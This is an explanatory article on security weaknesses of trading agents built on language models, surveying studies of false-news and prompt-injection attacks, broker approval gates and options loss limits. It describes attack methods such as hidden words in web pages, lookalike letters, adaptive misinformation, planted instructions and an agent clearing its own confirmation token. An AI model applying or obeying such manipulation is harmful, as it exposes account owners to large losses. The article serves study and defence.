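# Security weaknesses of trading agents built on large language models

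## How a language-model trading agent works and where it can fail

A trading agent uses a large language model to read market information and propose or place trades. The model is usually a general-purpose one, of the kind that also powers chatbots. Ordinary software around it fetches prices and news, keeps the account records and, if the owner allows it, sends orders to a broker. Earlier computer programs also traded on prices and, to some extent, on news. Language models can act directly on plain prose, so a headline or a forum post can influence a trade even though nobody wrote a rule for that kind of sentence.

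Robinhood already lets customers use outside AI agents to trade stocks for them, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com have since done the same (Wang and Saxena, *Fake News, Real Crashes*, 2026). Some agents only advise a person, while others have execution authority, which means they can send orders to a broker or exchange, with or without a person's approval.

### From a headline to an order

For their experiments Wang and Saxena built an agent small enough to follow from end to end: about 130 lines of Python around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. For a given stock on a given day, the program assembles a market snapshot *m*, with recent prices, trading volume and indicators computed from them such as moving averages. It adds a block of text *x* drawn from news and social media. The prompt also states what the account already holds, how much money it can spend,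 and a standing policy: follow the trend and hold one position at a time. The model replies in a fixed format that software can read:

π(*m*, *x*) = (action, quantity, take-profit, stop-loss)

The action is buy, sell or hold, and the quantity is a whole number of shares. The last two entries are the take-profit price, at which the position closes with a gain, and the stop-loss price, at which an automatic sale limits the loss. Suppose the account has $20,000 to spend, the share costs $100, the trend is up and the news is good. The reply might be to buy 160 shares with a take-profit price of $108 and a stop-loss price of $95. That trade commits $16,000 and risks about $800 if the stop-loss sale goes through at $95. Changing one sentence in the news might change the reply to hold.

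Most published designs have several parts. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes a loop of perception, memory, reasoning and execution. Perception often relies on tools, which are functions the model can call to look up a price or search for news. Memory includes both the account record (positions, open orders, cash and risk limits) and the text the model is currently working from, such as its earlier reasoning and any past episodes the software has retrieved. Xia and colleagues argue that the model should be able to read the account record but never write to it, because a language model can forget a holding or invent one.

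Designs also differ in what controls the sequence of steps. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes adaptive agents, in which the model picks its own tools and actions, from procedural agents, which follow a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. A third arrangement splits the work among several agents. *TradingAgents* (2024) imitates a trading firm, with specialised roles that debate before a trade and a separate risk team. Its tests did not use a live market, and its conclusion lists live trading as future work.

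Software has to turn the model's decision, such as "buy more", into an order with a side, a size, a price limit and an expiry time. The broker may reject the order or fill only part of it, and the account record then has to reflect the result. An advisory agent stops at the decision and leaves placing the order to a person.

### The points of attack

Yan and colleagues sort the weak points by component: market intelligence, strategy, the portfolio and its ledger, and trade execution. The list below uses these components and adds the links between agents.

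| Point on the path | What can go wrong there | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| News and social posts | A false or slanted item arrives among the real ones | An account on a public platform or, for more weight, a hijacked news outlet |
| Data tools | A server returns wrong prices, wrong news or both | Control of a tool the agent calls |
| Prompt | Someone rewrites the standing instructions, or planted text competes with them | For a rewrite, access to the operator's system; for planted text, any channel the model reads |
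| Memory | False records of past trades or lessons carry over into later sessions | Write access to the store, or a way to plant text there |
| Account data | Reported holdings, cash or completed trades differ from the real ones | Access to the interface between agent and account |
| Other agents | A misled agent hands its conclusion to the next | Only whatever misled the first agent |
| Order placement | Delay or misuse of the order tool changes what reaches the market | A way to control or overload that tool |

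The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. *Fake News, Real Crashes* assumes an attacker who can only post in public. Several of the *TradeTrap* attacks alter files and interfaces inside the operator's system, which requires a break-in, a malicious insider or a compromised supplier. Far fewer people can carry out this second kind of attack, so it isn't necessarily the greater danger even when it causes larger losses.

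Tools deserve particular suspicion because nothing in the usual set-up verifies that they are genuine. Yan and colleagues point out that the model uses whatever a tool returns if it looks relevant. One hostile server can supply a false price and a false news story that support each other. An agent that checks the story against the price then finds that they agree, although both came from the same server.

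Corrupted account data can mislead an agent even when its reasoning is sound. If the record still shows zero shares after every purchase, the agent has good reason to buy again.

In a system with several agents, the trader agent may receive only an analyst's summary of a post, which gives it little basis for judging the source, so it matters how information is routed between agents. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) matches an adversary to each agent's role, then compares four architectures that route the same three analyst reports differently. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) limits the attacker to evidence the system would accept anyway, mainly social media posts, and traces the effect of that evidence through agents that communicate in ordinary language.

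### Robustness and security

Most of the entries in the table could also happen by accident. A price server can break, for example, or a bug can corrupt a ledger. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), Wang and Saxena therefore distinguish robustness from security. Robustness is how well an agent detects warning signs, reacts in time, limits its losses and recovers when there is market stress or an error. Security is how it behaves when somebody manipulates its information sources or the agent itself, or uses a compromised agent against others in the market. A compromised agent can affect other agents without sending them messages, because its trades influence the prices they read.

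Reacting too slowly is an example of a pure robustness failure. Wang and Saxena estimate that an agent has to respond to a shock in under a tenth of a millisecond in high-frequency trading, and within about ten seconds in daily trading. *TradingAgents* takes over 240 seconds per decision, so a three-minute crash could begin and end during a single decision.

An attacker can cause market stress on purpose, either with false news or with trades in a stock so thinly traded that small orders move its price, and can take a position beforehand that profits when the agent reacts. If crashes came only by chance, a slow agent would do badly on a few days in a decade, and its owner might reasonably accept those losses for the gains on other days. That calculation fails when an attacker can choose the day and the stock. This is why Wang and Saxena treat a robustness failure as a path of attack. A good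 record through past crashes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody arranged those crashes around this agent's habits.

### Prompt injection and information injection

An attacker who can only supply text can use it for prompt injection or information injection. Prompt injection plants text in what a model reads to try to give it new instructions. For example, if an assistant reads online reviews to choose a restaurant for a Monday lunch, one review might tell any AI system reading it to answer in rhyme. Information injection plants false information without giving any instructions. A review might falsely state that the restaurant is closed on Mondays, and the assistant would rule it out because it is using the reviews as intended.

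Invented news is difficult for a trading agent to defend against because a filter that looks for commands won't catch it. Wang and Saxena describe the agent as having a contract to treat news as evidence and act on it, so an agent that acts on a plausible falsehood is still following it. In their view, nobody can tell a fake report from a true one of the same form by content alone. Telling them apart requires checking where the report came from and whether it is authentic (a provenance check), or comparing it with the agent's own market data.

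The line between information injection and prompt injection is not always clear in practice. One of the five techniques that Wang and Saxena class as information injection presents a few selected indicators and also tells the agent to decide on those alone, which is an instruction in the ordinary sense. The meaning of "prompt injection" also varies. In *TradeTrap* it means directly rewriting the agent's own decision prompts, which someone who can only post online could not do. Results reported under the same name can therefore involve attackers with very different capabilities.

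### The false tweet of April 2013

False news could move markets well before language models traded. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, the American news agency, and tweeted that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell from 14,697 to 14,554, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). Reuters' *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* reports that the plunge lasted three minutes and took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500, a broader index. Prices recovered quickly once the agency disowned the tweet. A group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, and the US Justice Department later charged members of the group over the hijacking and the false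 report.

It is hard to establish how much of the fall trading algorithms caused. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, describes services from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters that scored the words of news articles for trading algorithms, and a supplier that had let clients feed tweets into their programs since 2009. But Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex saw no reaction from high-frequency traders for 15 seconds after the tweet went out at 1:07:50 p.m., although their programs normally respond in milliseconds. He inferred from this delay that people probably sold first and algorithms followed. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, an academic article on the episode, cautions that the speed of events and the secrecy of the algorithms make causal claims difficult.

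The tweet was the simplest form of information injection. It contained a false statement from a source people trusted, but no instructions. Prices recovered within minutes, so investors who did nothing ended up about where they started, while those who sold near the bottom, manually or by program, lost money. Wang and Saxena have since tested current models on real hoaxes.

### How studies measure the damage

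A backtest replays a trading strategy on historical prices. Yan and colleagues replayed one October for about 100 stocks from the NASDAQ-100 index and started every agent with $5,000 and no holdings. If an agent ends such a month with $5,200 (a 4% return) without an attack and $4,900 (a −2% return) under attack, the attack accounts for the gap of six percentage points, provided nothing else differed between the two runs. *TradeTrap* ensures this by switching on one attack at a time.

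The differences in returns between runs are more informative than the returns themselves. The *TradeTrap* backtests leave out transaction fees and slippage, the difference between the price a trader expects and the price the trader gets. They also cover only one month, in which the undisturbed adaptive agent gained 7.81%. The annualized figure of 149.64% extrapolates from that month and should not be read as a forecast. Because historical prices do not respond to the agent's orders, a backtest also cannot capture any effect the agent would have had on the market. Xia and colleagues also warn about look-ahead bias, where a backtest gives the agent information that was not yet available at the time, such as the later, corrected version of a company filing. They found an account of how transaction costs were handled for only 47 of the 80 trading systems at the core of their survey.

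Drawdown is the fall in an account's value, or in a price, from a high point or other reference value. An account that starts at $5,000, climbs to $5,500, drops to $4,400 and finishes at $5,300 returns 6%. Its maximum drawdown, the worst fall from a peak to a later low, is $1,100 out of $5,500, or 20%. The same low is only 12% below the starting value, so the reference value has to be stated. The Dow's fall after the false tweet was a drawdown of just under 1%.

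Attack success rate is the share of trials that meet a study's own criterion for success. Wang and Saxena recorded the agent's decision on unaltered input, then added the false text and usually repeated the run ten times. They counted a run as a success if the action or the number of shares differed from the original decision. To rule out chance, they also repeated the unaltered input 150 times at the setting used for the attacks, and the decision never changed.

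If an agent's baseline decision is to hold, and six of ten runs under attack produce a different decision (four buy, two sell), the attack success rate is 60%, counting any change as a success. If the attacker wanted the agent to buy and the study counted only changes to buy, the rate would be 40%. If the baseline decision were already to buy, false good news might change no decisions, giving a rate of zero even though the attacker got the trade they wanted.

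Other studies measure different outcomes. *TradeTrap* reports returns, drawdowns and how much of an account sits in one stock. Judged by returns alone, an attack can look helpful if it pushes an agent into a stock that happens to rise. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* measures how well a poisoned signal survives as it passes from one agent to the next. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), which covers agents that trade options, contrasts its approach with work that counts flipped buy-or-sell decisions on positions whose value moves in proportion to the price. Because the studies define success differently and give the attacker different access to different agents, their success rates are not comparable. A 60% rate in one study may describe less harm than a 30% rate in another. Rates can be compared within a single study, where the agent, the baseline and the criterion stay the same.

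## Advice, execution authority and what deployed agents may do

An attack success rate that counts changed decisions does not distinguish between an agent that only advises its owner and one that can place trades itself. If a false headline leads both to predict that a stock will fall, the first writes a note to its owner, who must read it, believe it, decide how much to sell and place the order before any money moves. The second may already have sold the stock.

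The harm a wrong decision can do depends largely on who can stop the resulting order and on how much the worst permitted order can lose. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena call the first factor autonomy and the second write scope, rate each on a five-level scale, and apply both scales to agents that trade options.

### Who can stop an order

The autonomy scale runs from pure advice to trading with no check at all.

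| Level | What the model may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, advice | Produce analysis or recommendations, with no route to a broker | A program that emails a briefing before the market opens |
| A1, veto | Decline a trade that fixed rules have already approved | A contest entry whose rules choose and submit every trade |
| A2, human approval | Draft orders, each of which a person must approve in every documented configuration | Interactive Brokers' AI integration |
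| A3, a gate that can be cleared or disabled | Send orders past a check that the agent can satisfy itself, that is off by default, or that a documented setting removes | tastytrade's agent server |
| A4, no gate | Send orders straight to the broker | Alpaca's agent server |

A0 agents are advisory, and agents from A2 upwards have execution authority. A1 falls between the two, because ordinary software sends the orders and the model can block them but can't initiate a trade. If false news misleads the model, it may block a good trade or allow a bad one that it would otherwise have blocked.

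In practice A2 can look a lot like A0, since a person takes the final step in both. But someone acting on advice has to build the order, choosing the stock, the size and, for options, each part of the position, while someone approving a draft only has to press a button to accept a finished order.

Software at A2 and A3 may ask for confirmation in similar ways, so the boundary between them needs care. The broker tastytrade runs an agent server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside software. The agent first requests a dry run, which simulates the order and returns a token, and then has 60 seconds to submit the real order with that token. Because the same agent obtains and uses the token, this apparent confirmation establishes only that its two requests match. It may catch a careless agent, but an agent acting on planted text will complete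 both steps.

Wang and Saxena therefore grade a system A2 only if no documented setting removes the human step. An open-source connector for Charles Schwab accounts requires its owner to approve each order over the chat service Discord, but a start-up option turns the approval off, so the connector gets A3. The grade reflects what the software permits, even if an owner leaves the approval on and approves every order. OpenProphet, another open-source project, gets A4 because it keeps all its guardrails in one settings object that the agent can overwrite with a single call.

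A research prototype's grade describes the software as published and stops applying once somebody connects it to a broker. Neither of the two academic systems in the options study contains code for placing orders, so both are A0. The same is true of the seven academic code releases that Wang and Saxena audited in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*. Builders do copy such designs. *TradingAgents*, the imitation trading firm described earlier, had 108,459 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub when the options study counted them. Adding an order tool leaves the prompts and analysis unchanged but makes the system A4 unless the builder also adds a gate. Mistakes that previously affected only the written analysis can then lead to trades.

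The study grades each program by the most permissive configuration that its code or documentation allows. A program that trades simulated money until its owner turns on live trading therefore counts as a live trader. A program with no code for placing orders counts as an adviser, even if someone could easily add it.

### How much an order can lose

An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to trade shares at a fixed price, the strike, up to an expiry date. A standard US stock option covers 100 shares. A call is the right to buy them and a put is the right to sell them. The buyer pays a premium and can lose no more than that. The seller keeps the premium but must trade at the strike if the holder demands it, which is known as assignment.

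A seller can prepare for assignment. Somebody who sells a call may already own the shares, which makes it a covered call. Somebody who sells a put may set aside enough cash to buy the shares, which makes it cash-secured. A seller can also buy a second option that limits the loss on the one sold, and the pair is a type of spread. A seller who does none of this holds an uncovered, or naked, position. Write scope grades an agent by the riskiest of these positions it may open:

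| Level | Riskiest position allowed | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| W0 | None; the agent can only read | No loss from its own orders |
| W1 | Bought options | The premium |
| W2 | Spreads with a fixed maximum loss | A limited loss, with possible assignment on the option sold |
| W3 | Covered calls and cash-secured puts | Assignment, which can leave the account holding shares that have fallen a long way |
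| W4 | Uncovered options | For an uncovered call, a loss with no limit, because a share price has none |

Wang and Saxena illustrate the step from a spread to an uncovered position with a stock that the agent expects to hold steady or rise. The agent sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys a put with a strike of $95, collecting a net $1.00 per share, or $100 per contract. If the stock stays at or above $100, both puts expire worthless and the agent keeps the $100. If the stock collapses, the agent must buy at $100 but can sell at $95. It loses $5 per share, less the $1 it collected:

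($5 − $1) × 100 = $400

Now remove the $95 put. The agent still profits if the stock holds steady or rises, and it has still sold one put on the same stock with the same expiry. But nothing limits the loss until the share price reaches zero:

($100 − $1) × 100 = $9,900

| Share price at expiry | Spread, per contract | Without the protective put |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
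| $90 | −$400 | −$900 |
| $80 | −$400 | −$1,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

The maximum loss is almost 25 times as large. This calculation keeps the $1.00 credit fixed, but an agent that doesn't buy the second put would collect somewhat more, so the true maximum would be a little under $9,900. The larger credit also makes the unprotected position look better whenever the stock ends above $95.

A manipulation of this kind could therefore work without false statements. Protective options usually do expire worthless, and text that dwells on their cost can be accurate in every sentence, so a fact-checker would find nothing to reject. A study that counts changed buy-or-sell decisions would also miss the attack, because the agent's view of the stock does not change.

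An attacker could also alter parts of an options order without changing its direction. Wang and Saxena describe six kinds of manipulation, of which dropping the protective leg is the most severe. An agent might choose a strike that the price is unlikely to reach or an expiry that comes before the expected event. Misstated volatility figures could lead it to overpay. False urgency could make it chase or hold a position as expiry approaches, and it might mishandle exercise or assignment. The sixth kind requires an attacker who can trade as well as publish. The attacker learns the agent's habits from public trading records, prompts it to enter a thinly traded contract, and takes the other side. Wang and Saxena derived these manipulations from how options pay out and did not test any of them on a running agent.

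A broker can ban uncovered selling, and the study treats the dropped-leg manipulation as impossible under such a ban. That may be too strong, because a cash-secured put with a $100 strike can also lose up to $9,900 if the share price goes to zero. An agent with $10,000 in cash could drop the protective put and still hold a position the broker permits, with the same maximum loss as the uncovered one. The ban still matters a great deal because it limits that loss to money already in the account. In 2018 a fund run by people sold uncovered natural-gas options, and after an 18% price spike it told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and that they might owe their clearing broker more.

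### What 26 systems permit and enforce

The options study began with six GitHub searches, which returned 765 separate repositories. A keyword filter left 468 to read, and 215 of these qualified. To qualify, a system had to use a language model to make, propose or veto an options decision, or offer an interface for a model to do so. It also had to read options data and have enough public documentation to grade. The largest group of rejects, 114 repositories, contained no trading system. Another 52 were options programs in which no language model took part in decisions.

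Most of the 215 qualifying projects were new. Developers created 129 of them in the two weeks around a single options-trading contest whose lead partner was Alpaca, and 161 had no stars. The number of repositories is therefore a poor guide to how many people trade with such agents.

Wang and Saxena graded 26 systems in detail on 18 safeguards. They included all 8 broker interfaces and both academic systems that they found, the 7 open-source projects with at least 20 stars, and 9 less popular projects chosen for the variety of their designs. Full credit required enforcement outside the language model, in code, configuration or the broker's rules. A safeguard that existed only as a prompt instruction got partial credit at most, because an attacker who can feed text to the model is writing into the same context as that instruction.

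All of this describes documented designs at one point in time. The study did not attack running systems or measure actual losses, and its search found no public report of an autonomous options agent losing anyone money. The study counts a safeguard as absent if the broker doesn't document it, and counts a documented safeguard as present even if a user has switched it off. One person graded the first 13 systems. A language model helped grade the other 13, and a second pass, also with a model's help, rechecked those 13 systems' grades for autonomy, write scope and pre-trade limits. No second person graded the systems independently, so grades near a boundary are less certain than the round totals make them look.

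| Group | Systems | Can place orders | No mandatory human step | Can reach unbounded loss | Enforce a limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Open source, 20 stars or more | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Academic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open source, chosen for variety | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| All | 26 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 |

Seventeen of the 26 systems can trade without a mandatory human step: 10 have no gate, and 7 have a gate that the agent can clear or that somebody can leave off. Thirteen of the 26 can incur unbounded losses, including 10 of those 17. These counts are for the widest setting available. The study assumes the highest options level an account can have, so a customer whose broker has approved only buying options is safer than the grade implies. The study doesn't estimate what share of customers have the wider permissions.

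Of the 22 systems that can place orders, 10 have limits outside the model. Six of those 10 belong to the group chosen for variety, which can't be used to estimate how common a feature is. Among the other order-placing systems, 4 of 15 have such limits.

The category is also broader than its name suggests, because the study gives a mandatory human confirmation the same credit as a cap on order size or loss. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation appear to qualify through confirmation alone, since the evidence recorded for each describes an approval step and no cap. tastytrade also receives full credit, though its entry describes the self-issued token as the only built-in order gate and mentions no other limit. The count of 10 of 22 therefore doesn't show that ten systems have a hard limit, meaning a cap in code that the model cannot override. Four of the 22 earn full credit for the study's narrower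 safeguard, a maximum loss calculated and enforced before a trade is opened.

None of the 26 systems authenticates its text sources with a mechanism outside the model. Eight have something weaker, such as an instruction to prefer reliable sources or an optional check. None of the 26 enforces a comparison of its market data with an independent feed either. These two findings depend less on the choice of sample than the count of limits does, because the totals are zero in every group. Of the 22 systems that can place orders, 20 enforce no safeguards on any input, including tools, memory and messages from other agents.

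The two projects that enforce the most safeguards outside the model have almost no users. Their repositories have zero and three stars, and each enforces eight of the 18 safeguards, while no broker interface enforces more than three. One of the two, the contest entry in the autonomy table, submits each spread as a single order, so the spread can't reach the market without its protective leg. This can limit the agent's losses if it is deceived, but it doesn't make the agent harder to deceive, and the project has no documented check on the news behind its trades.

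### What brokers allow

Robinhood provides the most detailed public account of its arrangements, which have changed quickly. Robinhood (2026) launched agentic trading in May as a beta that supported only shares. The company later extended it to options for all its US customers. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can place trades only in a separate agentic account, which protects the owner's other money from the agent's orders. The agent can still read every Robinhood account its owner has, including account numbers, balances and order history.

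Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that lets these outside agents simulate a share order and see warnings, and another that places the order. Customers can review an order before the agent acts, but an agent told to proceed without approval can place trades without confirmation. The options study grades the service A3 for this reason.

On 29 September 2026 Robinhood (2026) announced a second route, Robinhood Agents, which customers set up inside the app without connecting any outside software. Customers must approve each trade by default, but they can change this setting at any time. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes approval as something users can opt for, but the company's announcement and its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, both give it as the default. Roberts also reports that users can limit how much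 an agent trades at a time. Robinhood Agents would still be an A3 service under the options study's rule because customers can turn approval off, although those who keep the default approve every trade.

Roberts also writes that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access from that week, while the company's announcement says the agents will come "soon" to eligible US customers. Over 150,000 customers had already opened agentic accounts through the earlier route. Robinhood says agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, and Roberts describes these uses as transactions. Most tools on the company's published list fetch information, such as a quote or a balance, so the number of trades is probably far smaller.

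Robinhood's pages differ on which options orders an agent may place. Wang and Saxena found that a support article described only bought options, while the order tool's documentation also allowed covered calls, cash-secured puts and spreads. They graded the tool W3. If the article is right, the most an agent can lose on an option is the premium. Neither description includes uncovered options, and the agentic account does not offer margin borrowing.

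The table's entries for the other brokers come from the same study and are based on the brokers' documentation and published code. Brokers revise their documentation monthly, so customers should confirm the current terms.

| Interface | Step before an order goes out | Riskiest options position |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Approval that the customer can waive | Covered or cash-secured |
| Alpaca | None | Covered or cash-secured |
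| tastytrade | A dry run that the agent completes itself | Uncovered, if the account allows it |
| Interactive Brokers | The customer submits every order | Uncovered, if the account allows it |
| TradeStation | The customer approves every order | Uncovered, if the account allows it |
| Public | None | Uncovered |
| Webull | None | Uncovered |
| OKX | None | Uncovered |

Alpaca's server sends an options order without confirmation as soon as the agent requests it, but the brokerage rejects uncovered options at every account level, whatever the agent's own code checks. At Interactive Brokers, a person submits every order, but the order can be for an uncovered call.

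Public, Webull and the cryptocurrency exchange OKX have neither protection in their documented order paths. Webull's published code contains controls on the size and value of orders, but neither of the two routines that validate options orders calls them. Someone reading the feature list would reasonably conclude that the limits applied.

Where a broker does allow customers to sell uncovered options, an agent usually inherits the permission of the person who connected it. US rules require a broker to consider each customer's experience and finances before approving them for particular options activities. That assessment doesn't cover the software that will now choose the orders. The Schwab connector doesn't check whether an option is covered, so the account's permissions determine whether the same code's potential losses are limited or unlimited.

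Under Robinhood's terms, the customer is responsible for losses. The company says it does not supervise, monitor or audit third-party agents, and warns that their strategies may be difficult to stop in real time. Roberts reports that it is unclear who would be legally liable, so a court might not leave the whole loss with the customer.

New data services may widen the range of text that reaches these agents. Robinhood's announcement lists subscriptions that customers can add to an agent, including one that tracks emerging stories in social media chatter across thousands of US stocks and another that looks for unusual options activity. Such feeds might help an agent trade well, but they also allow strangers' posts to influence the evidence it uses. Wang and Saxena expect reports of unusual activity to be one of the channels an attacker would use.

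### The case for human approval and its limits

Only 3 of the 26 systems require a person to approve every order in every documented configuration: Interactive Brokers, TradeStation and a small self-hosted terminal for crypto options. The requirement is useful because a person can notice that an order names the wrong stock, sells instead of buying, or is ten times the usual size. People also have information the agent lacks. If corrupted account records lead the agent to keep buying, the owner can see the real holdings in the broker's app and refuse the next purchase.

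Delay can also help. After the false Associated Press tweet of 2013, an owner who took five minutes to answer a request to sell would have found that prices had recovered. If the news had been true, the same delay would have been expensive.

But the owner may believe the headline too, as human traders probably did in 2013. Approval adds an independent check only when the owner consults a source the agent did not, such as a second news outlet, rather than relying on the agent's summary of the same evidence.

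With planted instructions or falsified tool results, the person approving the order may see nothing suspicious, because the approval screen shows the order but not the text that produced it. In the spread example, a customer who approves the order after it has lost its protective put sees a routine sale that collects a premium. The stock, direction and number of contracts are all as expected, but the order is dangerous because the line for the put is missing.

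Options figures such as implied volatility, the size of future price swings that an option's price reflects, are also hard to check by eye. Wang and Saxena give the example of a 30-day call bought just before a scheduled event, when implied volatility is 80%. If it drops to 25% afterwards, the option loses money unless the stock has risen by more than 8.7%. If the agent predicted a rise and the stock gained 6%, the trade would still lose money. An approver cannot see from a price chart that the option was too expensive, and an agent that received a false volatility figure from a tool will repeat it in its explanation, so human approval does almost nothing to catch the problem.

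A system like this still counts as A2 because the scale records whether a person has the opportunity to stop an order, not whether they could recognise a bad one. In the crypto terminal, that person has up to 30 seconds to stop an order.

Requiring approval also conflicts with many people's reason for wanting an agent, which is to have it trade without them. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops, which would let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock, including while its owner is asleep and can't review orders. Customers who want continuous trading therefore have a reason to switch approval off, and those who do will tend to be the ones whose agents trade most.

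Even a diligent approver controls how often the agent acts more than how much a single order can lose. All three systems with compulsory approval can still reach unbounded loss, because one approved uncovered call is enough. This is a reason to keep approval but also restrict the permitted orders. How useful approval is depends partly on what the approver sees. Wang and Saxena recommend that the confirmation arrive through a channel the agent does not control, apply only to the exact order shown, and display a maximum loss calculated by the broker. For the altered spread, the screen would show a figure close to $9,900 where the customer expected $400. A customer can notice that difference without understanding implied volatility, though the study did not test how many would.

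## Experiments with false and altered news

An agent's owner needs order limits and approval steps because the agent may act on false information. Three studies from 2026 measured how often that happens. All three replayed historical market data, so no real money was at stake. In one study, the attacker could alter a single day's headlines. In another, the attacker could add false news every day and rewrite part of the agent's prompt. In the third, the attacker could only post in public.

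### Headlines altered on a single day

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows one of the stocks that a trading system follows and can alter the headlines about it on one day. The attacker might be a dishonest editor, or someone who intercepts the feed between the publisher and the system. A person reading the altered headline would not notice the change.

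The language model in this system doesn't choose trades. It works out which company each headline is about and scores the headline's tone from −1 (bad news) to 1 (good news). A separate neural network forecasts the next day's price from past prices, and ordinary code combines the two signals for each stock:

Σ = *w*ₚΔ + *w*ₙ*s*

Here Δ is the forecast price change as a fraction of today's price, *s* is the average tone over the past seven days, and the two weights add up to one. The code buys if Σ is above a fixed threshold, bets on a fall if Σ is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise stays in cash.

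One alteration replaced letters in the company's name with lookalikes from another alphabet. The model then failed to recognise the company, and the system ignored the headline. The other added negative words to the web page's code, hidden so that the model read them but a browser didn't display them. On 1 August 2024, for example, the hidden words lowered the average score of nine headlines about the chipmaker Nvidia from 0.50 to −0.89. Because the system averages over seven days, that day lowered *s* by about 0.2 for a week.

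The test covered ten large US stocks over 14 months, from February 2024 to April 2025, with $1 million of starting capital and an allowance for trading costs. Without an attack, the system returned 19.22%. Rizvani and colleagues reran the test about 8,000 times, each time altering the headlines for one stock on one day, and measured the change in the final return.

The main model was FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text. Lookalike letters made it miss the company in 99% of headlines and lowered the final return by an average of 3.67 percentage points, or about $36,700. Hidden words reversed the tone of 66% of headlines and lowered the return by an average of 3.18 points. The largest drop came from altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024, which lowered the return by 17.7 points with either method and left the system with a return of about 1.5%. But altering Nvidia's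 headlines one day later raised the return by 4.58 points.

One day can matter this much because a different decision changes how much cash is available for later trades. The attacks usually lowered the owner's return. Ignoring direction, lookalike letters changed the return by an average of 4.46 points, which implies that total losses were about ten times total gains. A likely reason is that the news was valuable to this system, which returned only 7.9% when it traded on prices alone. Altering a less useful signal would probably have reduced the return by less.

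Rizvani and colleagues also surveyed 27 finance practitioners, 24 of whom thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade. The researchers chose whom to invite, and the survey measured opinions about plausibility rather than the occurrence of real attacks.

Attacks like these leave traces that software can detect. The researchers wrote a filter that converts lookalike letters back to ordinary ones, and it stopped every lookalike attack in their tests in under a tenth of a second per headline. However, the filter doesn't cover all lookalike characters or other ways to hide text, and it doesn't stop false news written in unaltered text.

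### Misinformation that adapts to the agent

In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that ran every day for 60 days. Their software introduced small errors into real news about Bitcoin, such as a changed figure, a reversed direction or a different cause. It kept only versions that stayed close to the original and got past a misinformation detector, and added them to the pool from which the agent retrieved its news. After each round, the software received feedback on whether the agent's decision had changed, and it reused the kinds of error that had worked.

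This attacker had more access than someone who posts in public. The attacking software received feedback and could also rewrite the agent's prompt to encourage biases such as overconfidence or an excessive fear of losses. The agent had a layered memory and chose each day whether to buy, sell or hold Bitcoin. The paper doesn't name the language model the agent used.

An attack counted as successful if the day's decision differed from the decision in a run without false news. This happened on 16 of the 60 days (26.67%). Without the changes to the prompt, it happened on 14 days (23.33%), so most of the effect came from the news. Liu and colleagues adapted three general-purpose methods for comparison, and these changed the decision on 9, 10 and 13 days. The attack led the best of them by three days in one two-month period. Liu and colleagues report no second run on unaltered news, so some of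 the 16 changes could be ordinary variation in the model's replies.

Most of the false items reached the agent without changing what it did. They made up 69% of the news it retrieved. One of the comparison methods had a higher retrieval figure (73%) but changed the fewest decisions. This study is the only one of the three to measure whether false stories reach the agent, separately from whether the agent trades on them.

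### Invented news about 15 US stocks

Wang and Saxena tested the small GPT-4o-mini agent described earlier on 15 US stocks, assuming an attacker who can only post publicly. They set the model's temperature (how much its replies vary) to zero for the unaltered baseline and to 0.1 for the ten runs with each added text. An attack counted as successful in a run if the action or the number of shares differed from the baseline.

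Wang and Saxena wrote 25 information-injection texts and 20 prompt-injection texts, which they used in 3,750 and 3,000 runs respectively. The decision never changed in their control runs on unaltered news, so random variation explains little or none of the result. They acknowledge that these controls don't rule out that adding any paragraph, even a true one, would have changed the decision.

| Text added to the news | Runs that changed the decision |
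|---|---|
| **Information injection, all** | **61.7%** |
| A false fact | 79.1% |
| False technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Simulated agreement among several sources | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| Claims about market mood | 50.7% |
| **Prompt injection, all** | **13.8%** |
| A claim to special authority | 22.8% |
| Direct instructions | 16.9% |
| Attempts to bypass the trading policy | 8.9% |
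| Commands to misuse tools | 6.7% |

Information injection succeeded in 62% of runs and prompt injection in 14%. According to Wang and Saxena, prompt injection succeeded less often because it has to override the agent's trading policy, which false news does not have to do.

Two details of how the texts were sorted could have distorted this comparison, but neither makes much difference. The agent has no tools, so commands to misuse tools could not work as intended, and leaving out those commands raises the prompt-injection rate to 16%. The one-sided selections of evidence also serve as instructions, as noted earlier, and leaving them out raises the information-injection rate to 64%.

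A bigger concern is that the added text in the main test appeared under a label marking it as adversarial. Later tests without the label covered false news but not prompt injection, so 14% may be too low for instructions that arrive as an ordinary headline. No one optimised the prompt-injection texts against this agent, either. The result is good evidence that simple false news works better than simple planted instructions on this agent, but it doesn't show that prompt injection is a minor risk for an agent with tools and a broker connection.

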